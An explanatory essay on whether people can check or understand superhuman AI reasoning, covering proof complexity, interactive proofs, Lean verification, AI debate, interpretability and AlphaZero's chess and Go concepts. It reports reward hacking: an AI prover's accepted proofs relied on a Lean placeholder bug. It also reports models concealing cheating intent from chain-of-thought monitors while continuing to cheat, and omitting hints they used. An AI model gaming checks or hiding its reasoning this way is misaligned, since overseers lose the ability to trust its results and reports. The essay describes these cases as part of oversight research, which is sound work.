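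This means that even if people could understand something given enough time, that may not help anyone who will ever live. Aaronson doesn't claim that it dissolves any philosophical problem, and it doesn't show that any particular truth is out of reach.

Paper and colleagues help a good deal, because nobody has to keep a whole argument in mind. Still, each reader can hold only a few items in working memory at a time, and someone has to see how the pieces fit together. People can also combine many pieces into a single item, which helps more. The letters F, B, I, N, A, T and O are seven items to most people, but only two to someone who knows the abbreviations FBI and NATO. A strong chess player sees one familiar pattern where Edward's child sees six separate pieces. A new concept can therefore make an explanation that nobody could follow compact enough to fit in working memory.

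### The length of the shortest proof

Mathematics is a good place to see how much concepts can do, because logicians can measure the length of a proof exactly. One might expect a short theorem to have a fairly short proof, or at least one whose maximum length people could work out from the length of the theorem. In any system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, this is impossible. Suppose there were a rule for calculating, from the length of a theorem, a limit that its shortest proof would never exceed. Then a computer could settle whether any given statement is a theorem:

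1. Calculate the limit for a statement of that length.
2. Write out every string of symbols up to the limit.
3. Check whether any of these strings is a proof of the statement.
4. If none is, conclude that the statement has no proof.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. It follows that no formula can use a theorem's length to set an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. However fast the formula grows, some theorem will need a longer proof than it allows. Some quite short theorems must therefore have no proof short enough for people or machines ever to write out.

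That result depends on keeping the axioms fixed. Kurt Gödel's speed-up theorem, also from 1936, shows that a stronger system of axioms can shorten some proofs by an arbitrarily large factor. His methods can be used to construct the statement "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than a googolplex of symbols." Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.

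If the statement had a proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than a googolplex of symbols, it would be false, and Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. So if the axioms are sound, the statement is true and has no proof that short. Peano arithmetic can still prove it by checking every shorter string of symbols and confirming that none is a proof of it. Anyone who adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent can prove the statement in a manageable number of lines.

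The statement is contrived, but the logician Harvey Friedman found more natural examples. One concerns trees, which in mathematics are diagrams of points connected by branching lines. It states that if the first tree in a sequence has at most 11 points, the second at most 12, and so on, then in a long enough sequence some tree will fit inside a later one. The number of symbols in its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic is at least the value of a tower of a thousand 2s, each one the exponent of the one below. The statement has a short proof in a system that can also describe infinite sets of numbers.

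Ordinary mathematics has milder cases. In 1905 Emanuel Lasker published a 98-page proof of a theorem in algebra. Emmy Noether later found a general concept that suited the problem better, and modern proofs take less than a page. The length of a theorem's first proof is therefore a poor guide to whether people could ever understand the theorem, and this applies to the unread proof of the Riemann hypothesis too.

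There is no guarantee that a helpful concept exists. The stronger system also has short theorems with enormous proofs, and so will the next system after that. One can always get a one-line proof by adopting the theorem itself as an axiom, but that explains nothing. People need some reason to believe a new axiom, and if a machine suggests it, a reason may be just what they lack. (Interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a strong prover, can sometimes let people confirm a result without reading a proof at all.)

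### An argument from physics

A recent argument concludes that a stronger reasoner's reasons must eventually pass out of sight. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, starts from the fact that thinking uses energy. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of heat that any system must give off when it erases one bit of information, so a thinker with a limited power supply can process only so many bits in a given time. Li turns this into an upper limit *B* on the complexity of any change that the thinker can take in as a single meaning:

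*B* ≈ *P* × *t* / (*k* × *T* × ln 2)

Here *P* is the thinker's maximum power, *t* the time available, *T* the temperature and *k* Boltzmann's constant. Complexity means the length of the shortest program that describes the change. A superintelligence with more power has a larger *B*, so it can take in at once what people would have to break into smaller steps. Li argues that if its strategy is "algorithmically irreducible", it can't be broken down this way. People could then check that the strategy worked but never know why. Li concludes that as a machine's predictions approach the best possible, they must become harder for a fixed observer to interpret.

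The numbers don't support this. Li gives the human brain about 20 watts. At body temperature, the formula then allows nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, enough to take in a trillion-page book at a glance. People can hold only about four things in mind, so something other than Landauer's principle must limit them. It's also unclear why heat should limit complexity in this sense, since a program's length doesn't determine how long it runs. Li introduces the limit as a postulate.

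The conclusion depends on what "irreducible" means. Any computation can be broken into steps small enough for a person to do with a pencil, so Li must mean that no manageable chain of steps exists. That may well be true of some machine reasoning. For example, a grid layout might work only because forty small effects add up. But Li assumes this and gives no way of telling how often it happens. The main example, AlphaGo's move 37, seems to show people catching up, since experts at first took the move for a mistake and later recognised it as decisive.

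A more accurate theory isn't always harder to understand, either. Kepler's ellipses predicted the positions of the planets better than the circles upon circles they replaced, and were easier to understand. The argument also assumes that what the observer can understand stays fixed, but algebraists who learned Noether's concept could follow in minutes a proof that had once taken 98 pages.

### Enlarging the mind

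If the limit lies in human brains, people might try to change their brains. Deutsch expects them to keep pace with machines by using the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel questioned whether anyone could increase a brain's speed and memory so easily. Much would also depend on the kind of limit. A larger working memory might be all that Edward's child needs. It would not help with McGinn's problem, which he thinks would require a mind that forms concepts very differently, perhaps one that thought about brains and experiences as people think about numbers.

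It also matters whether the extra capacity is part of the person's brain. A computer on a desk can do a great deal of reasoning without its owner understanding any of it. One participant in the discussion of Deutsch's book accepts that a person might come to understand anything if hardware were added to the brain slowly and worked seamlessly with it. But the participant says the enhanced person could not explain this new understanding to their earlier self, just as an adult could not explain to their kindergarten self what group theory, a branch of algebra, implies for the physics of semiconductors. The child could learn to manipulate the symbols but would have no idea why.

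The main difficulty with enhancement as an answer to machines that outthink people is that, unless everybody had it, the enhanced might understand the machines but everyone else would have to take their word for it. In *Catching crumbs from the table*, a very short story that *Nature* published in 2000, Ted Chiang imagines how this would affect science. The story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal, twenty-five years after anyone last submitted original research to it. Metahumans, whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before birth, now make the discoveries and share them through a digital link between minds. Human scientists interpret the findings that reach them in translation and take metahuman devices apart to see how they work.

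Parents in the story face the same division within their own families. If they choose the therapy for their child, they must either let the child join metahuman culture and become incomprehensible to them, or keep the child away from the link and stunt its development. Hardly any parents choose the therapy any more.

The editorial in Chiang's story expresses hope for a treatment that would let people upgrade their minds gradually. Human scientists have to look for it themselves, because it might never occur to the metahumans to do so. Such a treatment might help in real life too, because each person could explain things to others who were only slightly behind, as professors teach teachers and teachers teach children. Some of the explanation would probably get lost at every stage, and the last people to hear it might receive little more than the conclusion.

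## Checking an answer without understanding it

People can sometimes check a conclusion without seeing the reasoning behind it. If a machine gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, anyone can confirm this with one multiplication. Finding those factors by trying each prime in turn, starting at 2, takes 23 divisions. The gap between the work of checking and the work of finding widens quickly as the numbers grow. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in far less than a second, but no published method would let today's computers recover the primes from the product within a human lifetime.

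A finished sudoku is similar. Checking it means confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9, which teaches the checker nothing about how to solve a hard sudoku. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find, though nobody has proved it (this is the P versus NP problem). *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post by a computer scientist, says that any proof will have to be surprising, because the usual tools won't work.

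A completed puzzle shows that a solution exists, but not that it is the only one. To show that directly, someone would have to rule out every other way of filling in the squares, and the checker would have to follow every step. Similarly, a power grid program that finds a substation layout that removes an overload can show the layout to the engineers, but if it reports that no such layout exists, it has nothing as short to show them.

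### Questioning a prover who may be lying

A weak checker can do much better by asking questions. Suppose a colour-blind person doubts a friend's claim that two otherwise identical balls are different colours. The doubter hides the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would be right twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. After twenty right answers, the doubter can be almost certain that the colours differ, despite being unable to see the difference.

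In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover who may have any amount of it and may be lying. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and a dishonest one has almost no chance of getting a false claim accepted. The verifier picks the questions at random, so the prover cannot prepare for them.

In 1990 Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan found a way to do this for very long sums. Computer scientists call it the sum-check protocol. Sums matter because they can count things. If a sum has one term for each way of filling in a sudoku, and each term is 1 when the filled-in grid obeys the rules and 0 when it doesn't, the total is the number of solutions. A total of 1 means the solution is unique.

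The protocol can be worked by hand for a small formula:

*g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*xy* + *x* + 3

The arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers start again from 0 after 100, as hours on a clock start again after 12. The prover claims that the four results from setting *x* and *y* each to 0 or 1 add up to 16. The verifier could easily add 3, 3, 4 and 6, but suppose there were far too many terms for that.

1. The prover adds up the terms over *y* only, leaving *x* open, and sends the result, 4*x* + 6.
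2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 for *x*, gets 6 and 10, and confirms that they add up to 16. The verifier then picks a random value for *x* between 0 and 100, say 5, for which the prover's formula gives 26.
3. The prover now has to show that *g*(5, 0) and *g*(5, 1) add up to 26, and sends 10*y* + 8.
4. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 for *y*, gets 8 and 18, and confirms that they add up to 26. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 7, for which the formula gives 78.
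5. The verifier calculates *g*(5, 7) without help. It is 70 + 5 + 3 = 78, so the verifier accepts the claim.

Suppose the prover lies and claims that the total is 17. Sending the true formula, 4*x* + 6, would expose the lie in step 2, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 5*x* + 6, which gives 6 and 11. But two different straight lines meet at one point at most, and these two meet only at *x* = 0. Unless the verifier happens to pick 0, the prover has to defend another false value. At *x* = 5 the false formula gives 31, but the true sum is 26. To hide this, the prover might send 15*y* + 8, which agrees with the true formula only at *y* = 0. At *y* = 7 it gives 113, which is 12 modulo 101. The verifier calculates the value itself, gets 78, and so detects the lie.

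The prover gets away with it only if the verifier picks the one unlucky number in either round, so a false claim survives with probability at most 2/101, or about 2 percent. Three independent runs bring this below one in 100,000. In general, for *n* variables that each appear to at most the power *d*, and arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, the limit is

*n* × *d* / *p*

so a verifier with many variables should choose a large prime.

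Each new variable doubles the number of terms but adds only one round of questions. Someone might need sixty years to go through the billion combinations of thirty yes-or-no conditions. If a manageable formula described how the conditions combine, that person could check a claim about their total in thirty rounds, without learning why the total is what it is.

Later in 1990 Adi Shamir, building on this protocol, proved one of the best-known theorems in computer science:

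IP = PSPACE

IP contains the yes-or-no questions that a verifier can settle by questioning a prover, with the verifier's own work growing only as a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows in the same way, however long the computer takes. Many of these questions appear to have no short written proof, such as whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. The theorem that IP and PSPACE are equal means that a strong enough prover could convince a beginner that the position was won without teaching them any good moves, and the beginner would only have to do arithmetic.

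This is about as much as anyone could hope for from checking without understanding, but it has two demanding conditions. First, the prover has to be powerful enough. For the hardest questions in PSPACE, even an honest prover would apparently need an astronomical amount of time, so a superintelligence running on real hardware couldn't always act as the prover. Second, the question needs an exact mathematical form, with a formula that the verifier can evaluate at a point, which a question like "Will this drug help more people than it harms?" doesn't have.

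### What a proof assistant certifies

When someone has written out a full proof, it can be checked more directly with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Mathematicians have always had to take some results on trust, because none of them can check everything they build on. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, they tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. Lean, the most widely used proof assistant, lets them rely on a program instead.

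Such a program can check, for example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it equals 2*k* for some whole number *k*. Call the two numbers 2*m* and 2*n*. Their sum is 2*m* + 2*n*, which equals 2(*m* + *n*), so it is even. Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that determines whether a proof is accepted, checks that each line follows from the definition or from a rule such as taking out a common factor. It works much like the type checker in a programming language, which rejects a word where a number belongs. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof of it is an object of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by checking its type.

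People rarely write every step themselves. A larger program, the elaborator, fills in what they leave out. The elaborator has bugs, but the kernel rechecks what it produces, so most of its mistakes should do no harm. Strangers can work together because neither the elaborator nor the author needs to be trustworthy. Fifty-seven young researchers came to a Simons Foundation workshop in June 2025, where some of them completed a formal proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. Software engineers with a few hours free at weekends had already done part of the work.

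AI systems now write most such code on request. Formal proofs can be extremely long, and mathematicians call the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version the de Bruijn factor. A reader of *Navier-Stokes and Lean* reports factors of around 1,000 for some results about Turing machines. At that ratio, a one-page argument would become a thousand pages of code. Hardly anyone would read that much, and nobody has read the code of the Riemann proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and a colleague released three results on fluid flow in September 2026 but held back a fourth because Lean had not finished checking it.

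If Lean accepts a proof, a formal statement follows from certain axioms and definitions. One worry is whether that statement matches what people meant. For example, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this may prove something true but useless. Two readers of *Navier-Stokes and Lean* discussed how sure anyone could be of a proof that Lean had accepted. One, after asking better-informed people, thought a mistake in writing down the problem was likelier than a bug in Lean. The other thought an unsupervised swarm of AI agents might find a bug and exploit it.

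Someone could also change the definitions. If the file defined an even number as one that equals 3*k*, the proof above would still work with every 2 changed to a 3. Lean would then certify that the sum of two even numbers is even, but the theorem would be about multiples of three. A reader who looked only at the last line would not notice. Extra axioms are a similar risk, because two axioms that contradict each other can be used to prove anything. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, which began an online discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) accepts that an author may sometimes need to assume an earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but reckons that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

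And the checker itself may have a bug. In May 2025 the logician Mario Carneiro found one in Lean's kernel, which Lean's developers have since fixed. Another bug had a stranger history. In an older version of Lean, a command that searched for a proof could fail, silently insert a placeholder that means "proof missing" and give no warning. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a set of proofs by its AI prover, and a Lean user noticed that some of them depended on this bug. No one has to suppose that the AI meant to cheat. Training that rewards accepted proofs will reward this trick as well as any other. (A standard command that lists the axioms behind a proof would have revealed the placeholder.)

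Lean's developers and users have built tools for these cases, including Comparator and SafeVerify. Someone trustworthy first writes a short "challenge file" containing the statement and its definitions but no proof. The tool then tests whether the submitted code proves exactly that statement with no extra axioms. In the discussion Rute began, Timothy Chow points out that this is much easier for a famous conjecture than for a minor lemma in a new paper, because few people will check how the lemma was formalised. Elliot Glazer thinks mathematicians have now thoroughly examined Lean's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

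People can therefore rely on a proof assistant instead of reading the proof, but somebody still has to read and understand the challenge file. That is a much smaller job, though it takes someone who knows both the subject and Lean.

### Debates between machines

Most questions that people want to ask a superintelligence don't have a challenge file. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to get some of the benefits of interactive proofs for questions in ordinary language. Two AI systems give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which one gave more true and useful information. The proposal rests on the hope that lying in such a debate is harder than exposing a lie.

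Suppose one AI system says that a new substation layout is safe and another says it isn't, because a short circuit at a certain point would produce more current than the breakers there could interrupt. The first replies that the current would be lower because one line would be open. The second answers that the switching schedule closes that line again at six o'clock. The dispute now depends on that one entry in the schedule, which an engineer can look up even if they could never have judged the layout as a whole.

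As in the sum-check protocol, each exchange in a debate replaces a large claim with a smaller one until the judge can check what is left. Irving and colleagues showed that a judge limited to polynomial time could in theory answer any question in PSPACE by watching a perfectly played debate. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that could identify a handwritten digit from six pixels with 59.4 percent accuracy. When two debaters chose the six pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9 percent.

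Unlike a revealed pixel, a step in an argument can be false. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious problem with this in 2020. A dishonest debater can give a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and the honest debater may be sure the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the mistake. The sum-check protocol avoids this because a false formula disagrees with the true one at nearly every point, so a random question almost always exposes it. But an argument in words may have only one false step in a hundred, and a judge who checks one step at random will usually miss it. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed rules that avoid the problem for some arguments, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on very small errors in the probabilities of many separate steps. It isn't known how many important arguments meet this condition.

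Another approach is to train a machine to give answers that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2024 with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They then rewarded a larger model for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role and with wrong ones when it played a "sneaky" role. Over several rounds the verifier got better at catching the sneaky solutions, and people with little time found the helpful ones easier to judge. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging its solutions as they had before that training. However, the model trained to be checkable improved in accuracy only about half as much as the one trained only to be correct.

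Debate has also done fairly well with human judges. Khan and colleagues (2024) had AI models argue about questions on short stories that the judges had not read. People picked the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. The debaters could support their claims with quotations that a tool checked against the story, which probably helped a lot. Rahman and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and climate change on which many of the judges already had strong opinions. Judges who heard two AI advisers on opposite sides were right 4 to 10 percentage points more often than those who heard only one.

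In the story experiment, the judges were missing information. A superintelligence would more often have the same information as its judges and reason about it better. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI judges in both situations in 2024. Debate clearly helped judges who hadn't seen the text. When the judges had all the information but were weaker than the debaters, debate only sometimes improved on letting them answer alone. It still did better than a single adviser, who might give the judge a persuasive but wrong explanation with nobody to object. So debate seems a good protection against one-sided advice, but there is much less evidence that it makes up for weaker reasoning.

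### Judging research that nobody can score

All these experiments used questions to which the researchers already knew the answers. Research proposals are harder to judge. AI companies hope to have AI systems do much of the research on making AI safe, and somebody has to decide which projects are worth doing. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that automated researchers will only produce flawed work faster if they can't recognise an unsound idea before devoting time and computing power to it. They have collected 1,099 real research proposals to test whether AI models can recognise unsound ideas, using reviewers' views as a stand-in for the truth.

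*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models judge safety research as experienced researchers do. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the research proposals. Four researchers scored the proposals for each prompt on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study measured agreement by comparing one pair's preferences with those of the other pair, who hadn't heard the first pair's discussion.

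Before the discussion, the researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent for preferences that researchers still felt strongly about after talking. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only comparisons in which the two scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs of proposals, for which they estimate that a human researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77 percent of the time.

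The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on about 55 of the 92 pairs, or 60 percent. Guessing would get 46 on average. Almost all the other models scored too close to chance to tell apart from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so luck may explain some of these results. Still, models that do very well at other work show little sign of sharing the experts' judgment here.

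It is less clear that the models' own judgment is bad. The researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague, which the models had not done. Fable 5 also did better, at 69 percent, on pairs of proposals that answered different prompts, and Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same prompt give too much weight to how well each one fits the prompt. Most importantly, the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Nobody carried out the 92 pairs of projects to see which would have been more useful. A model much better than the experts might disagree with them often and score badly, and no one could tell it apart from a model that was guessing.

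### What can be checked and what cannot

AI models do far better at research when an experiment can test the answer. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems, each with a measurable score. A model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, and a separate AI did all the programming. To reach the same score, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing for its experiments as the best human expert on each problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known faults in AI models, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Because both studies used scores to judge the work, neither result required anyone to understand why a method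 worked.

Like a formal statement, a score may not capture what people meant. A model could learn to do well on a test of deception and still deceive people elsewhere, so Chen and colleagues also tried their methods on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on larger models. The improvements largely held up. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people can hand over tasks scored by an easily checked number even to AI systems they don't trust. People would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. It is also hard to measure whether a safety technique will keep working on models more capable than today's.

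People can sometimes check an answer by waiting to see whether it turns out to be right. *Proof of Time* describes a test in which AI models see only the evidence available before a certain date and forecast which scientific ideas will later win prizes or collect citations. Later events show which forecasts were right, so no expert has to judge them. But citations measure attention as much as merit, and the method is of little use to someone who must decide today. Waiting is also a bad way to check a plan whose failure would be a disaster.

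People can check an answer they don't understand if they understand the question exactly and can detect a wrong answer with the time and resources they have. Factors, finished sudokus and formal theorems meet these conditions. So does a substation layout, as far as overloads are concerned, because a simulation will show them. This kind of checking fails when nobody can say precisely what a good answer would be, or when a mistake would show up only in a situation that hasn't happened yet. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation that Lean can verify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but can't determine whether a theorem is interesting. People need to understand the subject, or else rely on trust, to decide whether a safety technique will hold for the next generation of machines or whether a city should build its industry around a grid that only a program can run.

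## Finding a machine's concepts and teaching them to people

A new concept can shorten a long argument, as Noether's did for Lasker's 98-page proof. A machine that reasons better than people about some subject may already use concepts like that, and people who learned them could judge more of its answers for themselves. But a trained AI model doesn't come with a list of its concepts, so somebody has to find them first.

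OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed". Engineers train a language model by having it predict the next word of a text, then adjusting billions of numbers inside it so that the real word would have been slightly more likely. They repeat this step an enormous number of times. Later stages reward the model for solving problems or behaving well. Nothing in this process requires any of the numbers to represent something people have a word for. Researchers can find small mechanisms in the resulting model, much as neuroscientists do in the brain, but Pachocki writes that no description they can fully understand captures its overall action.

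A network can also store more distinctions than it has numbers to store them in. With only two numbers, it could use one for "dog" and the other for "cat", or it could treat the pair as a point on a sheet of paper and use five directions, 72 degrees apart, for five different things. A signal in one direction would then register at 31 percent of its strength in the directions on either side, which does little harm if the five things rarely occur together. Nelson Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that small networks do this. Anyone who watched a single number would see it respond to several unrelated things.

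### Reading the chain of thought

Language models put some of their reasoning into words, which helps people understand it. Before answering a hard question, a model usually produces a chain of thought, which people or other models can read. OpenAI has relied on reading these chains of thought more than on any other method to check how its models behave in unfamiliar situations.

The idea depends on training that rewards only results and never grades the chain of thought. A model then gains nothing directly by keeping a bad plan out of its reasoning. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect the reasoning from later pressure to make it presentable. In a 2025 study, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI applied such pressure by penalising a model whenever its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat on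 programming tasks. The model learned to leave the intention out and often went on cheating.

A chain of thought can be incomplete even without that pressure. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only about a quarter of the time.

In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought is "progressively diminishing", and gave three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so it can no longer keep training pressure cleanly away from the reasoning. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, they can do more without writing their reasoning down.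 According to Fortune (2026), models can in some cases complete complicated, multi-step tasks without a chain of thought.

The essay gives no measurements, so it is hard to tell how large the decline is. Still, OpenAI depends on the method, and Pachocki, its chief scientist, has little reason to exaggerate the problem. He hopes to fix the problem partly by training monitors that also read the activity inside the network.

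### A network that adds by turning a dial

Interpretability research tries to find out what goes on inside a trained model and describe it in terms people can use. Much of it starts from a concept people already have. To look for "the king is in danger" inside a chess program, researchers collect positions where the king is in danger and others where it isn't, run both sets through the network, and search its internal numbers for a pattern that separates them. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* used methods of this kind to find many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had trained by playing against itself, without any human games to learn from.

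Sometimes researchers can work out a network's whole method. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small network they had trained to add numbers modulo 113. It gave correct answers for pairs of numbers it had not seen in training, so it could not simply have memorised the sums.

The network's method is easier to follow on a clock face, where 7 + 8 makes 3:

1. Turn each number into an angle. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240.
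2. Add the angles. The network holds the cosine and sine of each angle, so it needs a rule from school trigonometry: cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*. Here that gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0. A similar rule gives a sine of 1. Together these belong to an angle of 90 degrees.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and the total. The answer 3, at 90 degrees, scores 1. Its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1. The highest score wins.

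On a dial with 113 numbers, the neighbours of the right answer would score more than 0.998 out of 1, too close to the right answer's score to tell them apart reliably. The network therefore adds up the scores from several dials that turn at different speeds. Only the right answer gets the maximum score on all of them.

Mathematicians have used this way of breaking things down into rotations or waves, called Fourier analysis, for two centuries. Nanda and colleagues noticed that a handful of frequencies dominated the network's internal numbers, and confirmed their explanation by removing frequencies and checking how the answers changed. Their account is a good example of the compression that Wilkenfeld identifies with understanding. Its three steps replace thousands of numbers, and anyone who knows the steps can predict how the network will treat a new pair.

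Park (2026) notes in *Automation Without Understanding* that the researchers could decode the network only because they recognised Fourier structure. The example suits Park's case for public funding of mathematics, but the point seems right. If the network had used undiscovered mathematics, the researchers could still have measured its numbers and tested which ones mattered, but they might have had no better description of the method than the numbers themselves.

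### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A concept that people don't have yet is hard to look for, because nobody can give examples of it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) got the examples from AlphaZero instead.

AlphaZero consists of a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program, which uses those estimates to explore possible continuations. The search leaves a record of the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and the lines it considered worse. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains each preference. At the layer of the network they studied most closely, every position produces 16,384 numbers. Call these numbers *z*⁺ for a position on the preferred line and *z*⁻ for the matching position on a worse line. The method looks for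 a list of weights *v* such that, at each step along the lines,

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. So *v* is a scoring rule that never scores the worse line higher. (For plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.) Among the rules that pass, the method chooses one with few non-zero weights, since a concept should contain nothing unnecessary. The method must exclude a list of all zeros, which would pass every comparison.

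Most rules found this way would be uninteresting, so the researchers narrowed the search. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, hoping to catch ideas it had learned late. They also compared AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. The positions were about equally varied, but at the layer in question AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent directions of activity, compared with 7,857 for the human games. This is a rough sign that AlphaZero's games contained something the human games lacked.

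Next they filtered the candidate concepts for teachability. For each one, they chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than one in five of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. If the concept is real, this training should help the student with positions it hasn't seen, and should help more than the same amount of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. For some of the surviving concepts, the student learned as much from a short course of examples as it would have from 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training.

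A second filter, for novelty, kept only the concepts that could be reconstructed more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. It removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Only about 17 of every thousand candidates passed both.

The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

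In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. This seemingly wasteful detour leaves Black's king so weak that White can later give up the queen and still be better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two afterwards.

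The four players improved from 0 of 12 puzzles to 5 of 12, from 4 of 12 to 7 of 12, from 3 of 12 to 5 of 12, and from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 percent. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept is one observation, the counts of gains and losses imply a standard error of at least 0.3, but luck alone would still rarely produce such a gain.

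Another possible explanation, besides luck, is that the grandmasters learned only that the answers in this experiment tended to be strange, and started looking for strange moves. Unlike the computer students, they had no comparison group trained on random AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think players of this strength look for unobvious moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept, which is fair for four people and about a hundred attempted puzzles.

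Some of the failures may also hide partial learning. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose another. One player had found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle, where White ignores being a pawn down and gains space, but rejected the corresponding move in a later puzzle because Black could keep the extra material.

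Finding the right move in a new position is one part of understanding. The experiment didn't test whether the players could explain a concept or say when it would fail, and its designers also had trouble doing so. They roughly describe one concept as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word.

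### Move 37 and the professionals

Go players had to learn from a machine with even less help. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, in Seoul. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's to press it toward the edge of the board. Players call this a shoulder hit and normally make it closer to the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line, which, according to the usual teaching, would give the opponent too much territory along the edge.

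Commentators at first thought somebody had misplaced the stone. They then said that they didn't understand the move, then that such moves were known to be bad, and eventually that it seemed to work, according to a participant in the online discussion *What was so great about move 37*. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, says in a text published by Google Arts & Culture that no experienced human would have played the move. AlphaGo had put the chance of a human choosing it at one in ten thousand. It could estimate this because DeepMind had trained part of it on human games. It played the move anyway because its search rated the result highly. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

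The participant in the discussion remarks that people watching the commentary saw experts learning but learned little about good Go themselves, because nobody in the room understood the move. Lee said afterwards, in a remark published by Google DeepMind, that one of AlphaGo's moves had convinced him the program was creative. AlphaGo produced no explanations for its moves, so players had to work out the reasons over the following years with the help of similar programs, which became widely available in 2017.

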